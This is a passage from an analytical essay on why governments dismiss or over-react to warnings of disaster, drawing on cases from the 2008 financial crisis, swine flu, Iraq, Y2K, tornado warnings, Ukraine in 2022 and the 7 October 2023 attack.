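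The best evidence on this point is how the IMF treated different countries. It warned many emerging economies about their risks, although it often had less data on them. After 2001 it ran a regular exercise to find the most vulnerable emerging economies, and in September 2007 this identified every one that later needed an IMF programme. Some senior staff and board members had suggested including rich countries as early as 2003, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments concerned. When economists then applied the new method to data from 2006, it put the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk. They had designed the method after the crisis, so this is weak evidence that they would have caught it in time, but better evidence that the IMF chose not to look.

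The IMF's staff objected to some of this in a formal reply (IMF, 2011). They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered the contrary opinions but wrongly rejected them because there was much more evidence on the other side. They pointed out that financial experts from many countries and backgrounds had also missed the crisis, while most of the people who foresaw it were economists with British or American doctorates, like the IMF's own. They also thought that missing data had mattered. Supervisors had been reluctant to share figures on banks' hidden exposures, which could have shown whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it.

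They were right about the groupthink label, since anybody can apply it to a consensus that turns out wrong. Their point about data is weaker. An economist who cannot see where the risk lies has reason to say so, but the IMF reported that risk was widely dispersed and that American banks were sound. The evaluators noted that the IMF's April 2008 estimate of possible losses as high as a trillion dollars used only data the IMF already had access to. Some senior officials in rich countries called that estimate alarmist.

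### Evidence that the optimists were sincere

Officials and bankers may also have believed what they were saying. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, tested this for bankers by looking at their own home purchases. Bankers who expected a crash had a reason to keep selling mortgage securities, because they earned bonuses, but no reason to buy expensive houses for themselves.

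Cheng, Raina and Xiong used public records to trace the home purchases and sales of a sample of 400 middle managers who worked in securitisation. For comparison, they did the same for stock-market analysts who did not cover house-building and lawyers who did not specialise in property. They then checked whether the managers had sold homes before prices fell, or had avoided buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006.

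"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" (2014) examined the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers in securitized finance. The average manager neither timed the market nor bought cautiously, and some groups bought especially aggressively during the boom. These managers had better access to mortgage data than almost anyone, yet they risked their own money on housing before prices fell.

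The study covers middle managers, not chief executives or regulators, so it does not settle the question for everybody. People also buy homes to live in, so a manager with a large bonus might move somewhere bigger despite mild doubts about prices. A manager may also have known that particular loans were bad without expecting a national crash. Sincere belief is also compatible with bad incentives, because somebody whose income depends on rising house prices has a reason to believe the optimistic forecast and not to look hard for evidence against it.

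In *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), Kristopher Gerardi, Christopher Foote and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, defended those who had been optimistic about house prices. They reviewed what economists had written before the crash and found optimists, pessimists and many who would not commit to either view. They argued that economic theory offers little guidance on the correct price of a house.

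A simple model shows why it was hard to tell whether house prices were too high. In theory a house is worth its yearly rent divided by the gap between the interest rate and the rate at which people expect rents to grow. If a house rents for 10,000 dollars a year, the interest rate is 6% and people expect rents to grow by 1%, the house is worth 10,000 ÷ 0.05, or 200,000 dollars. If the interest rate falls to 5% and people expect rents to grow by 2%, it is worth 10,000 ÷ 0.03, or about 333,000 dollars. Two small changes therefore raise the value by two-thirds, and nobody can observe future rents. In 2005, many economists explained high prices by pointing to low interest rates.

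In a later paper, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), the same economists argued that investors understood what a fall in house prices would do to subprime securities but thought such a fall unlikely. In 2005, for example, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17% if prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but they put the chance of such a fall at 5%.

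The argument is strongest against the claim that Shiller was obviously right. It is weaker as a defence of regulators, who needed to ask what would happen to the banks if house prices fell, and could do so without knowing the correct price of a house. On Lehman's figures, a precaution was worth taking if it cost less than about 5% of the loss it would avert. The argument also doesn't address Gramlich's objection, which was to the loans themselves. All three economists worked for the Federal Reserve system, which had an interest in the conclusion, but their evidence is public and anybody can check it.

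### Dirk Bezemer's list of successful forecasters

In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer published *"No One Saw This Coming"*, titled after a common excuse. He searched for people who had predicted the crisis and named about a dozen, including Shiller, Roubini, Dean Baker, Wynne Godley, Steve Keen and Peter Schiff. He counted only forecasters who had explained their reasoning, linked a property slump to a wider recession, published the prediction beforehand and given some idea of the timing.

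These rules are good at excluding lucky guesses and people who claimed foresight afterwards. Bezemer thought many of the forecasters succeeded because they tracked debts and the flow of money between households, companies and banks, which the standard economic models of the time largely left out. The IMF's evaluators made a similar criticism of its models.

But Bezemer chose the forecasters after the crisis, so his list, like Clarke and Eddy's, leaves out people who used similar methods and were wrong. Some forecasters on the list also got important things wrong. Schiff expected the dollar to collapse, but investors fled to it during the crisis. Bezemer required a link to recession but not an account of a banking panic, so Rajan, Borio and White are absent.

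The list refutes the claim in his title, since at least some people saw a crisis coming and gave reasons. But it cannot show that an official in 2005 could have picked them out.

### Why the warnings failed to persuade

The people who had to respond mostly heard these warnings and did not believe them. Kohn had read Rajan's paper closely enough to answer it in detail. So this case does not fit well with the idea that leaders accept a warning and then put off acting. The remaining question is whether officials disbelieved these warnings because of noise or because of fixed beliefs.

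Noise explains much of why officials misjudged house prices and nearly all of why they failed to foresee the date of the crisis. It explains less of why they missed the risks in the loans and derivatives, because they repeatedly turned down chances to learn more. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt opposed a request for comments on derivatives, and Greenspan refused to send examiners to the lenders. Lamdany and colleagues record that the American authorities also declined the IMF's repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 to carry out a full assessment of their financial system. That assessment might not have found the problem, since a similar one in Britain in 2006 was reassuring. But officials cannot easily blame a lack of information that they chose not to collect. Secrecy also mattered less than at Pearl Harbor, because although supervisors withheld data from the IMF, they could see the data themselves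 or had the power to demand them.

Officials gave similar reasons for refusing very different proposals, as one would expect from a fixed belief. Born wanted information on derivatives, Gramlich wanted inspections of mortgage lenders, and Rajan wanted closer supervision and better incentives for fund managers. In response, officials relied heavily on the idea that private firms would look after their own interests and that government interference would do more harm than good. Kohn stated this as a doctrine in 2005, conceding only that markets needed more disclosure and safer systems for settling trades. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he had found a flaw in the doctrine and was shocked that lenders' self-interest had not protected their shareholders. He had no obvious reason to say this unless he had believed the doctrine.

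Incentives made the belief comfortable. Banks were earning large profits, families were buying homes, and politicians of both parties liked the result. Bankers had easy access to senior Treasury officials, and an IMF economist who repeated the consensus risked little. It is hard to say how much of the optimism came from ideology and how much from self-interest, because for most of these people both supported the same conclusion. Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study of middle managers' home purchases suggests that conscious deception was not the main problem, at least in that group.

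Judging the warnings by who gave them would have helped governments little. Born, Gramlich, Rajan and White had expertise and respectable positions, but so did Kohn, Summers and Greenspan, and a government that listened to the best-qualified economists in 2005 would have heard mostly reassurance.

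## How often warnings of disaster turn out to be wrong

Every case so far began with a disaster, after which somebody looked back and found a person who had foreseen it. A sceptic can say that this search would find ignored warnings however well governments behaved, because people also warn of many disasters that never happen, and hardly anybody investigates those. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, governments had early warnings and took no preventive action.

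Sceptics complain that historical records tend to preserve the warners who were right and leave out those who were wrong. They also point out that a warning that came true may look more convincing afterwards than it did when it arrived, an effect psychologists have tested in the laboratory.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on what people now call hindsight bias. A medical journal republished the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He later wrote, in *Hindsight bias*, that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work.

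Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as true, though only one was. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the evidence in the passage.

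| Ending | Chance given by students who did not know the ending | Chance given by students who thought this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the test six times, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that something happened thought it had been more likely than other students did, by an average of about 11 percentage points. The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats than those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

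In the second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as if they did not know it. They still overestimated how likely that ending was by about 9 points on average. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who had read an ending overestimated by a similar amount. Members of an inquiry have much the same task when they decide what an official could have known.

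FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these results and two failures.

Even if hindsight bias is as large as Fischhoff found, it is moderate. An inquiry member who would have put the chance of an attack at 20% beforehand might put it at about 30% afterwards. That could make a reasonable doubt look negligent. It does little to excuse the UN's refusal to protect Dallaire's informant, or the Federal Reserve's refusal to send examiners to mortgage lenders, because those steps were easy enough to be worth taking at much lower odds. But Fischhoff's students, who had nothing at stake when they read about Nepal, may have been less biased than people judging a disaster that killed their fellow citizens.

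### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a type of influenza that normally infects pigs. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and tests suggested that up to 230 soldiers at the base had caught it. David Sencer, the director of the government's Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating everyone in the country. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for 135 million dollars to pay for this.

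The virus did not spread beyond the base. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the government liable for injuries, and vaccination began on 1 October. Clinics had vaccinated more than 40 million people by mid-December, when the government stopped the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. The government paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation, and Sencer lost his job in 1977.

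Sencer had warned that a pandemic was a strong possibility, so its absence does not show that he was wrong to warn. Even a small chance of a pandemic could have justified the campaign under the earlier rule for acting on doubtful warnings. Suppose that a pandemic would have killed 200,000 Americans and that vaccination would have saved half of them. With only a 2% chance of a pandemic, the campaign would have saved 2,000 lives on average.

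The decision to begin injections in October is harder to defend, because by then the virus had been absent for months. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the next administration, thought officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak. Supporters of immediate vaccination answered that influenza could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That was a serious argument in March, but it grew weaker with every month that passed without a new outbreak.

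### The estimate of Iraqi weapons in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq in about three weeks, because senators wanted one before they voted on going to war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although some of them dissented. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. A presidential commission wrote in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

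Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed. Meyer's 2016 article on over-reaction cites an official estimate that American military operations after September 2001, mainly in Iraq and Afghanistan, had cost 1.6 trillion dollars by 2014, many times the cost of the swine flu campaign.

The estimate was only partly to blame for this. Vice-President Dick Cheney had declared in August 2002, before the senators asked for the estimate, that there was no doubt Iraq had such weapons. Meyer thinks the intelligence assessments were broadly correct given the available information, and blames politicians for selecting and distorting it. The commission was much harder on the analysts, who had relied partly on an Iraqi defector's invented story about mobile biological laboratories. The two views are closer than they look. It was reasonable to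 suspect that Iraq still had chemical weapons, because it had used them in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, but the analysts were wrong to state much of this suspicion as fact.

The analysts were probably more willing to believe that Iraq had the weapons because they had missed earlier threats. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than the intelligence agencies had thought, and in 2001 the agencies failed to stop al-Qaeda's attacks. But inspections after 1991 seem to have pressured Iraq into giving up the weapons that the agencies still believed it had.

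### The year-2000 problem

To save memory, many programmers had stored only the last two digits of a year. In the 1990s engineers warned that on 1 January 2000 computers might treat "00" as 1900, disrupting banks, power stations, aircraft and other systems that relied on dates. Some commentators predicted a general collapse. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American companies and governments would spend about 100 billion dollars on the problem, and worldwide estimates were several times that.

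The new year brought only minor failures. One of the more serious was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and about 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

A quiet new year was likely whether the Y2K danger had been small or engineers had repaired a large one, so it gave little support to the many people who concluded that the warning had been a hoax. Suppose an observer in 1999 thought a small danger and a large one equally likely. If the danger was large, she thought there was a 90% chance that repairs would prevent serious trouble. If it was small, she thought there was a 99% chance of no serious trouble. After the quiet new year, she should lower her estimate that the danger had been large only from 50% to about 48%.

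Unrepaired systems are better evidence than repaired ones of how serious the year 2000 computer bug was. Countries such as Italy and Russia started repairs late and spent much less than the United States, but they had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because these countries depended less on computers and often used software that its makers had already corrected. Engineers had also tested systems before 2000 by setting their clocks forward, and some failed. The tests are good evidence that the bug was real, but they cannot show how much damage it would have done across a whole economy.

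Engineers accurately warned that programs with two-digit years would go wrong unless somebody fixed them. The prediction of a general collapse has much less support. An ITWeb columnist makes a similar distinction, arguing that talk of an apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control.

### Handel's paradox

In the 1970s, Michael Handel described how a correct warning of a surprise attack can come to look false. If a government heeds the warning and mobilises, the enemy may call off the attack. Handel thought that even afterwards nobody could be sure whether the mobilisation had been justified. The disputed Israeli alarm of May 1973 may be an example.

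Handel's paradox weakens the sceptic's case, because some of the false alarms in any count may be warnings that worked. It also gives every mistaken forecaster an excuse. Forecasters who use it should show that the response could have removed the threat, and there is often evidence to check this. The 1976 vaccine cannot have stopped the swine flu virus, which had disappeared months before the first injections. In Iraq, the invaders could search the country and read its government's files for evidence of the threat. It is hardest to tell whether a warning worked when an adversary's plans remain secret, or when everybody took the same precaution and there is no one to compare them with.

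### How well intelligence forecasts score

These three cases show that false alarms can be expensive, but not how common they are. To measure that, someone has to record every forecast before the outcome is known and check all of them afterwards. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not do this and therefore do not know how accurate they are.

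A Canadian government unit is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote there between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to most of their forecasts. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the unit then checked the forecasts against what had happened.

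Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found that 94% gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. They also calculated the mean Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074. That score left out forecasts that were too vague to check or had no number attached. When Mandel and Barnes included these under cautious assumptions, the score was no worse than 0.097.

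The analysts were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was greatest on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence in about 2,000 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. A minister who assumes that such analysts exaggerate and discounts their forecasts further will make the error larger.

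This is encouraging evidence about analysts' skill, but most of their forecasts were not warnings of disaster. The published figures imply that the forecast events were not rare, happening either about 40% or about 60% of the time. If only 1% of possible threats were real, an analyst who judged 94% of both the real and the false ones correctly would still raise about six false alarms for every correct warning.

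### What false alarms do to the people warned

Tornado warnings are closer to warnings of disaster, and there are enough of them to calculate how often they are wrong. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. False alarms take up people's time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time the researchers valued at $2.7 billion a year.

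A bigger worry is that false alarms lead people to stop responding. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different shares of false alarms, allowing for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. Raising the share of false alarms by one standard deviation, a measure of how much places differ, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The paper also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

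Later researchers have often failed to find that false alarms make people less willing to follow warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have done so. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* describes a survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, Japan, after a tropical storm in 2023, in which believing that false alarms were common had no significant effect on what people did. However, PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms did make people less willing to follow weather warnings.

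The disagreement may come partly from what the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries across the country, while the surveys recorded what people said they had done. The American survey also had little variation in how often warnings had been false. The average respondent lived in a county where almost nine in ten had been, and about 30% lived in counties where all of them had been. A large effect of false alarms everywhere now seems unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Ministers may also react differently from households, since sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour, while mobilising an army can be very expensive.

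### Why misses and false alarms belong in one study

Meyer argued in his 2016 article that scholars should study over-reaction and under-reaction together, because nobody knows which is more common. A scholar who looks only at disasters will recommend more warnings, more receptive leaders and earlier action. Meyer thought that governments that took this advice might first over-react at great cost, then become paralysed because they had more warnings than they could respond to.

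He compared three cases of each kind. The over-reactions were the invasion of Iraq, the response to the 2009 swine flu, and the closure of northern European airspace after an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010. In that last case, aviation authorities followed guidance to avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days, ten million passengers had to change their plans, and the industry lost more than 1.7 billion dollars. Five days after the eruption, the authorities began to allow flights through thinner ash.

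Meyer suggests that the same conditions lead governments to under-react to some threats and over-react to others. Governments apply the lesson of a recent, vivid event to a threat that only resembles it. American central bankers had coped well with the fall in technology shares in 2001, so they expected to cope with a fall in house prices. Epidemiologists had learned from avian flu to expect a lethal virus, so they over-reacted to a mild one. Governments also assign a threat to a single office that sees only part of the problem, and leaders misread evidence when they strongly prefer to act or to do nothing. After a failure, leaders may promote people who had predicted disaster, but Meyer warns that these people may be more pessimistic rather than better at forecasting.

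If he is right, listening harder to warners would have prevented some of the disasters described earlier and caused others. But all six of his cases are prominent failures, and he did not check how often governments responded well under the same conditions. He presents the three causes as hypotheses.

### The study that would settle the matter

To test the sceptic's claim properly, researchers would need to record every serious warning a government received over a period, before anybody knew the outcome. For each warning, they would note the predicted harm, the date by which it was expected, the warner's estimate of its probability, and the government's response. They would also score the warner's traits at the start, because scorers who know who was right tend to see the traits they expect. Years later they would check what happened and calculate how often warners with each trait had been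 right. Recording the government's response would help with Handel's paradox, since a warning that nobody acted on cannot have prevented the harm.

*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, and they tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics.

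| Evidence | Recorded before the outcome? | Traits compared | Warnings of disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence forecasts | Yes | Seniority | Mostly not |
| Tetlock's tournament | Yes | Many | Mostly not, since participants answered set questions |
| US tornado warnings | Yes | None | Yes |
| Mazur's health warnings | No | Several | Yes |

Of these studies, Mazur's came closest to comparing kinds of warner. He found that alarms reaching the press from scientists who worked in a conventional way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. This weighs against Clarke and Eddy's preference for unusual thinkers, but it rests on only 31 warnings, and Mazur already knew which had proved true when he looked for traits that distinguished them. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he also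 took his cases from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies, which would leave out warnings that the public never noticed.

The full study would be slow. If a government recorded 200 serious warnings a year and 2% of them were true, it would need five years to collect 20 true ones, and longer to confirm them. Mazur chose health alarms from a generation earlier so that scientists would have had time to judge them.

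## When the warning was specific: Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

Officials who ignore a warning often say it was too vague to use. In the summer of 2001 American officials did not know the target or method of the attack they had been warned about, and in 2005 Rajan could not tell central bankers what would start the crisis he feared. If vagueness were the main problem, governments would respond well to detailed warnings. Two recent attacks test this. American and British intelligence services described Russia's invasion of Ukraine months before it happened, and Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 more than a year before it.

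### What Washington and London knew

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and supported separatists in the country's east. In April 2021 it massed troops near the border, then withdrew some of them without attacking. By early November about 90,000 troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022).

The best-known account of what followed is a Washington Post reconstruction based on interviews with more than three dozen American, Ukrainian, European and NATO officials. Many of these officials had an interest in showing they had been right, but the warnings were public before the war. Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022) repeats the Post's finding that American agencies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and army. In October 2021 President Joe Biden's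 advisers told him that Russia would attack that winter. They relied on satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources, but could not give a date, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*.

The advisers had to explain why this build-up differed from the one in April, and part of their answer was Russia's spending. Hot Air (2022), a blog that quotes the Post, reports that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, pointed to sharp increases in Russian spending on military contingencies and reserve forces at a time when the pandemic response was short of funds. A government that only wants to frighten a neighbour has much less need to pay for reserves.

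Vladimir Putin's intentions were harder to read than his troop movements, because he confided in very few people. In March, former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could read Putin's own messages. They thought the agencies had more likely intercepted those of other Russian officials, since more people had to know about an invasion of that size as the orders spread.

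### The decision to share and publish

Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to tell the Russians what the United States knew. Haines briefed the NATO allies in Brussels, and American officials gave Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, more detail than before. In early December they gave the Washington Post satellite photographs from an unclassified intelligence document. According to a critical essay in Harper's (2022), the officials counted 70,000 Russian troops near Ukraine, fewer than OPB's figure for a month earlier, and predicted that the number would reach 175,000. In January the British government named a former Ukrainian member of parliament it said Russia was considering as a puppet leader.

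Officials hoped that publishing Russia's plans would make it harder for Moscow to invent a pretext, and perhaps make Putin reconsider. Analysts call this "prebuttal". *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, lists its risks, including exposing sources and issuing so many alerts that people stop believing them. If publication had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion, critics would probably have considered the warning a false alarm, as Handel's paradox predicts.

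### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin doubted it

Only Britain and the Baltic states took the warning seriously, according to *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022), a summary of the Post's findings by Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT. The others doubted it for several reasons.

The historian Tooze writes that the memory of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 hung over the 2021 warnings about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. American and British officials were again asking allies to accept secret intelligence about a hostile leader's plans. Most of the public evidence was satellite photographs, which showed the troops but not what Putin meant to do with them. Sceptics could also point to April 2021, when Russian troops had massed near Ukraine and then not attacked.

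Another reason governments doubted the warnings was that the invasion seemed irrational. France's chief of defence staff said afterwards that his services had expected conquering Ukraine to be enormously costly and thought Russia had other options. German officials also doubted that a full invasion was coming, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began.

In late January, Zelensky told foreign reporters that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. He later said that a public warning the previous autumn would have cost Ukraine 7 billion dollars a month. Russia could have done a lot of harm just by keeping Ukraine in a state of alarm, so his caution was defensible while the threat was uncertain. But it also left ordinary Ukrainians less time to prepare.

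Naming dates did not make the warnings about Ukraine more convincing. In mid-February 2022, press reports citing American officials named the 16th as a possible day for the attack, but Russia invaded eight days later, on the 24th.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the allies who doubted the warning that the United States would take diplomacy seriously if they took planning for sanctions and military deployments seriously. This let them prepare without first agreeing that the warning was true.

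### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The same services misjudged how the war would go. The Intercept (2022) reported in October that American intelligence had expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two at most. The Biden administration had secretly withdrawn some intelligence personnel from Ukraine, and the CIA had begun planning to support an insurgency against a victorious Russia. A former senior intelligence official said of the agency's reporting, "They got it completely wrong." The account relies on unnamed officials, but Russia's failure to take Kyiv is undisputed.

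The error mattered because officials can use a warning to choose a response only if they also know what the response would achieve. An official who expected Ukraine's army to collapse within days had little reason to send it expensive weapons that Russia might capture. As the former intelligence officer complains in The Cipher Brief, governments substantially increased lethal aid only after the invasion. The pessimistic forecast may explain some of the delay.

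The French were wrong about whether Russia would invade, but they judged more accurately how much it would lose by invading. Their mistake was to assume that Putin saw those losses as they did. The Americans forecast a quick Russian victory, which made an invasion look like a reasonable gamble for Putin, and so perhaps easier to predict. If so, they were partly right for the wrong reason, although their evidence about Russian orders and money did not depend on that forecast.

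### Hamas's plan and the officers who read it

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The army's own inquiry traced the idea to the 2014 war in Gaza. According to DW, the inquiry found from captured documents and interrogations that Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after he became head of Hamas in Gaza in 2017. He intended to launch a surprise attack on the Gaza Division, the Israeli formation that guards the border, and take hostages. Israeli intelligence did not know that Hamas had considered carrying out the plan in May 2021.

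Most of what the public knows about how Israeli officers handled the plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall", comes from the press. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*, which draws partly on testimony to a military committee, reports that Israeli intelligence obtained an outline in 2018 and a much more detailed version in May 2022.

Most senior officers who discussed Hamas's attack plan thought the group was using it to build up its forces and did not mean to carry it out soon. This was plausible, since armies write plans for wars they never fight. The plan also described an attack far larger than anything the army's Southern Command had prepared for. The command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The General Staff worried more about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets, and most intelligence work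 on Gaza focused on them.

The plan therefore got little attention. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, Southern Command summarized a conference in about 60 pages, with one page on a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the war did not know that intelligence had found its core in 2018. Ynet's sources think the officers might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had been working on it for five years.

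### The analyst's email and the observers' reports

On 19 September 2023 Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence service, issued a dossier on Hamas's training. Fabian describes it in *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* as a warning that Hamas was preparing a large-scale invasion. The dossier covered exercises in which elite fighters practised raids on Israeli towns and army posts, and studied how to hold hostages and when to kill them.

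A noncommissioned officer in the unit, whom the press calls by her initial, "Vav", then emailed several officers to argue that the training showed Hamas already had forces able to carry out Jericho Wall on command. She thought Israel would probably have too little time to prevent the attack, and proposed making plans to limit the damage. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror, replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary". According to Ynet, only two or three relatively junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could actually carry out the plan.

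Soldiers who watched the border through cameras at Nahal Oz, about a kilometre from Gaza, say they also reported unusual activity for at least three months. They saw Hamas members training several times a day, digging holes and placing explosives near the fence. By their account, nobody who received the reports acted on them. The soldiers gave these accounts after the attack, so hindsight could have sharpened their memories. Written reports from the time would show what they said.

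Vav's proposed drill would have taken few resources, and the army could have held it without knowing when an attack would come. *IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes the army's inquiry into Paga, a border outpost where 18 soldiers died. The inquiry found that the troops had never trained for a large-scale assault and lacked the equipment and prepared defences to face one. So even officers who doubted that Hamas would attack could have given the outposts a better chance.

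### The night before the attack

The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, published a summary of its findings in March 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 45 SIM cards came into use in stages between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The agency sent a message that this, together with other signs, could point to a Hamas offensive, but officers discounted it because a similar number of cards had become active at the same time the year before, when nothing happened. At 4.30 on the morning of the attack, the agency's head, Ronen Bar, briefed his deputies, and the service sent a team south in case of an infiltration.

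The more likely an officer already thought a Hamas attack was, the more the SIM cards should have worried them. Suppose Hamas would certainly activate the cards before an attack, but would also activate them in one in ten quiet periods. An officer who put the chance of an attack at 0.1% should then raise it to about 1%. One who had taken Vav's dossier seriously and started from 2% should raise it to about 17%. So the officers who had dismissed the dossier in September were likely to dismiss the cards in October too.

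The officers also misjudged the scale. Even a 1% chance of 1,200 deaths is an expected loss of 12 lives, which would justify waking the border troops, but an officer who pictured a few dozen attackers had much less reason to do it. The assumption that Hamas was deterred lowered the officers' estimates of both the probability and the damage in the earlier rule for acting on doubtful warnings. Sending a small team was a reasonable response to the small raid they had in mind.

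### What the Israeli inquiries concluded

The army published its main investigations in February 2025. It admitted that it had grossly underestimated what Hamas could do, and a military official called the result a "complete failure" (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). The army judged the surprise more severe than that of 1973 (Zitun, *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*). JNS reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had not heard of Jericho Wall until about two weeks into the war, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command.

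Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's probes. In his November 2025 report, he rated five of them failures, partly because investigators lacked expertise or had looked only at the hours around the attack. His committee gave six causes for the disaster, including the army's neglect of Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News, the committee also concluded that units had gathered good information that could have led to an alert, so a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. A senior officer told Ynet that the General Staff had labelled Hamas a "terror army" years earlier but kept planning for a much weaker enemy.

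Turgeman's committee also complained that the army had not investigated the officer who raised the alarm. In response, Eyal Zamir, who succeeded Halevi as chief of staff, appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how the army had handled the plan. In July 2026 Numa said publicly that the army had failed "to realize that we did not understand Hamas". He also criticised units that thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture, according to Israel National News.

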